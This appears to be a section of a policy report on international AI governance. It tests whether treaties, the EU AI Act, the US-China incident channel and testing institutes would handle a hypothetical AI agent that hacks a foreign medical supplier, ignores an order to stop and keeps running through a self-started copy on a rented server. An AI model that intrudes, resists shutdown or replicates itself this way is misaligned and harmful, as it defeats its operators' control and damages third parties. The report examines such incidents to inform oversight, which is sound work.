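Suppose a company in country A runs an AI agent for its customers. On Monday the agent breaks into the computers of a medical supplier in country B. An engineer notices on Tuesday and orders the agent to stop, but it has already started a second copy on a rented server, which keeps going. To make the case as favorable to the texts as possible, assume that B is in the EU, that the company sells its model there and has signed the EU's code, and that both countries have accepted all the other texts, including the Council of Europe's treaty once it is in force.

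| Text | Who has to act | What they have to do | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | A's government | Ensure that somebody is answerable; address the harm | No date | A's government, in its reports to UNESCO |
| OECD principles | AI actors, meaning mainly the company | Manage the risk and keep records; a means of override "should be in place" | No date | Nobody for this incident; an OECD committee reviews governments' progress |
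| Council of Europe convention | Both governments | Have measures to assess and reduce the risk; consider a ban | No date | Each country's own oversight body; a conference of the parties can discuss it |
| EU AI Act and code | The company | Report the breach, then send updates | Five days after learning of its model's role | The EU's AI Office |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nobody in particular | Cooperate | No date | Nobody |

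Only the EU's rules set a reporting deadline. The company learned of the break-in on Tuesday, so its first report is due by Sunday. The AI Office could then demand documents and order the company to withdraw the model from the European market, though this would not stop a copy on a server the company does not control.

Small changes to the case remove even that. If the agent had escaped during internal training, the EU's reporting duty would probably not apply, as Küsters concluded about the Hugging Face incident, and the Council of Europe's treaty might not apply either. If B were outside the EU, the report would still go to European authorities, but the Act would not require the company to warn B. The refusal to stop has no reporting deadline of its own in any version of the case.

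None of the five texts requires A's government to contact B's, requires anyone to help B find the second copy, or names an official in A whom B could ask. B might get more use from the Council of Europe's older Convention on Cybercrime, which gives its members a network of contact points that operate day and night. But that treaty deals with crimes people commit intentionally, and nobody intended this break-in. The police in A might help anyway, if only because they could not yet rule out a human hacker.

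### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to create the missing communication channel, at least between themselves. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable given how fast the technology had moved. After a summit in Washington in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

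The published terms are only a few sentences long, and the United States and China used different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's English version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI" throughout. This difference probably does no harm in itself, but agreeing on what counts as an incident will be harder than agreeing on a name.

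Neither the US nor China has publicly defined a threshold for alerts. By mid-November they had also not announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the channel was meant to let either side swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. On 11 November he said he still hoped to build it and to exchange testing standards (凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026)).

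A US-China channel for AI incidents would mainly help keep either side from misinterpreting one. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, report that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have only minutes to decide what the interference meant. Experts from the two countries proposed putting nuclear systems off limits to AI, keeping people in charge of consequential cyber attacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). Christopher LaRoche similarly warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could misread a technical event as an attack (cited in EconoTimes).

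If the hypothetical company were in California and its victim in Shanghai, an American official could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the break-in. But a government that had ordered it would say the same. The warning would be more convincing if it included technical details that China could check, such as the address of the server running the second copy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, though he expects distrust to hinder it.

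When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent gave a narrower account of the meeting, saying that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He announced no progress on the incident channel in that interview. The military agreement is valuable, but it limits only what governments may delegate to AI, so it would not have prevented the break-in in Shanghai.

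Unofficial talks have got further on definitions. At the thirteenth round of a dialogue between Chinese and American experts, participants worked through specific scenarios to understand what each side meant by "loss of control", according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. The governments could save time by borrowing this work.

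### Coalitions and testing institutes

Two groups of states acted outside the universal bodies in autumn 2026. On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that had recently bypassed the safeguards on their tests. The launch included 22 leaders from 20 countries, among them Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands, according to the president's Finnish-language release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders wanted mandatory safety tests, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

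The leaders say they want to keep the most advanced models under human control. But neither Finland nor Norway is home to a leading frontier developer. The two countries can ask for mandatory testing and make it a condition of selling in their markets, but they cannot send inspectors to developers in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

Some of the companies joined the second text. On 9 November in Paris, governments, researchers and large AI developers pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*). According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. This declaration is separate from the February 2025 Paris summit statement, and its subject is much closer to Bletchley's.

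In the hypothetical case, a company that had joined the Paris pledge would be expected to warn others about the break-in. Much would depend on how the signatories decide which incidents are serious. Developers would also have to test for propensities, which the Seoul ministers named alongside capabilities, because tests for dangerous capabilities do not reveal propensities.

The network of national AI safety institutes could help with both kinds of test. At the Seoul summit in 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to create it (Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*). Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have run joint exercises, including one on AI agents, to check whether testers in different countries get the same results from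 the same model. China is not a member.

The word "safety" has gradually disappeared from the names of the British and American AI institutes and the international network they belong to. In 2025 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network then renamed itself after measurement, evaluation and science. This need not be a retreat from addressing loss of control, since the new name describes the joint testing quite well, and a technical network may survive changes of government better than one with a contested word in its title. However, while the institutes compare methods through the network, it does not give one member a right to demand an explanation when another member's company causes an incident.

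### Are so many bodies a problem?

Academics were arguing for a central institution before the recent incidents. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp pointed out that a single body can carry more political weight and spare small countries the cost of attending many meetings. Scattered bodies also allow states and companies to choose the forum that suits them best. But they also warned that a central body can be slow and brittle, and may have to choose between wide membership and demanding rules.

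More recent writing has mostly repeated these positions with new evidence. Donahoe complained that fragmented rules send mixed signals to developers and investors. At the same event, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, argued that consistent international standards help, and named incident reporting as an area to coordinate. By contrast, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. Civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical measures to reduce risk, and broader regimes grew from those. The paper lists a compute threshold, testing before deployment and incident reporting as tools that could work together without a common regime.

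The history of the texts supports the second view on one point. The EU's AI Act includes the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control, and discussions at the summit prompted the OECD to add its override clause. Neither change would have been likely if there had been a single body that needed the agreement of 193 states. The burden of having several bodies falls mainly on countries outside the smaller groups, whose officials have to follow negotiations in which they have no vote.

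Several bodies can write competing rules for years and gradually learn from each other, but in an emergency a country needs one number to call and an official in the other country with the authority to act. Gomez and colleagues found no working criteria for when a country should involve others. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the coalitions, the US–China deal and the UN's processes might eventually come together at the UN. That would be an improvement if the UN kept a shared list of contacts and definitions. Smaller groups can do the testing and enforcement sooner, so the UN need not take them over.

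According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica asked countries to work on "minimal viable interoperability" before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. This would consist of shared terms, comparable classes of risk, and incident reports that can pass from one country's system to another's. Later steps would include recognising each other's tests and audits.

### Which proposals depend on agreement about loss of control

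A shared definition of an AI incident needs the least agreement. Governments could require a report whenever an AI agent enters a system without permission or keeps running after its operator has ordered it to stop. Both events are observable, so a government that expects superintelligence and one that considers the idea absurd could use the same form without settling whether the agent had goals. Their experience with the reports might narrow the disagreement.

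Verification means checking that a state or company has done what it promised, and how much states must agree on first depends on the promise. They can check that a developer stores its model securely without agreeing about loss of control, since theft is reason enough. To check that a model will accept shutdown, however, they must agree that resistance is a danger and then agree on a test for it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes a route to enforcement. Developers would have to demonstrate to their own authorities that a system will not cross agreed red lines, and states that failed to enforce this could lose access to markets. Such a penalty might persuade a small exporting country, but the United States and China could retaliate.

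Red lines are promises never to do something, or never to build a system that does it. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on some by the end of 2026 (MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025)). With less than a month left, governments had no general agreement on red lines. They can agree on some without sharing a view of loss of control. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council, concerns misuse, and a requirement for human control of nuclear weapons limits what commanders delegate. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission does require a shared view, because a government that considers the danger imaginary would see the ban only as a restriction on its companies.

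Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two powers postpone red lines and limits on releases until they have rebuilt some trust. They would start by sharing tools for a few narrowly defined risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. This order seems sensible for two governments that distrust each other, but it is slow, and the summer's agents acted before any agreement was in place. The two governments could open the incident channel without waiting for the other steps, because an early warning that can be checked is useful even to a government that expects to be lied to.

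Licensing, which Yoshua Bengio recommended to the Security Council, probably needs the most agreement of these proposals. A regulator could refuse a licence on other grounds, such as a model's ability to help people make weapons. But to refuse one because people might lose control of the model, it would need a test, a pass mark and a government willing to hold back a valuable product when the evidence is disputed. One country could introduce such a licence alone, but its developers would then ask why their foreign competitors did not need one, and the government would have to raise the question with other governments.
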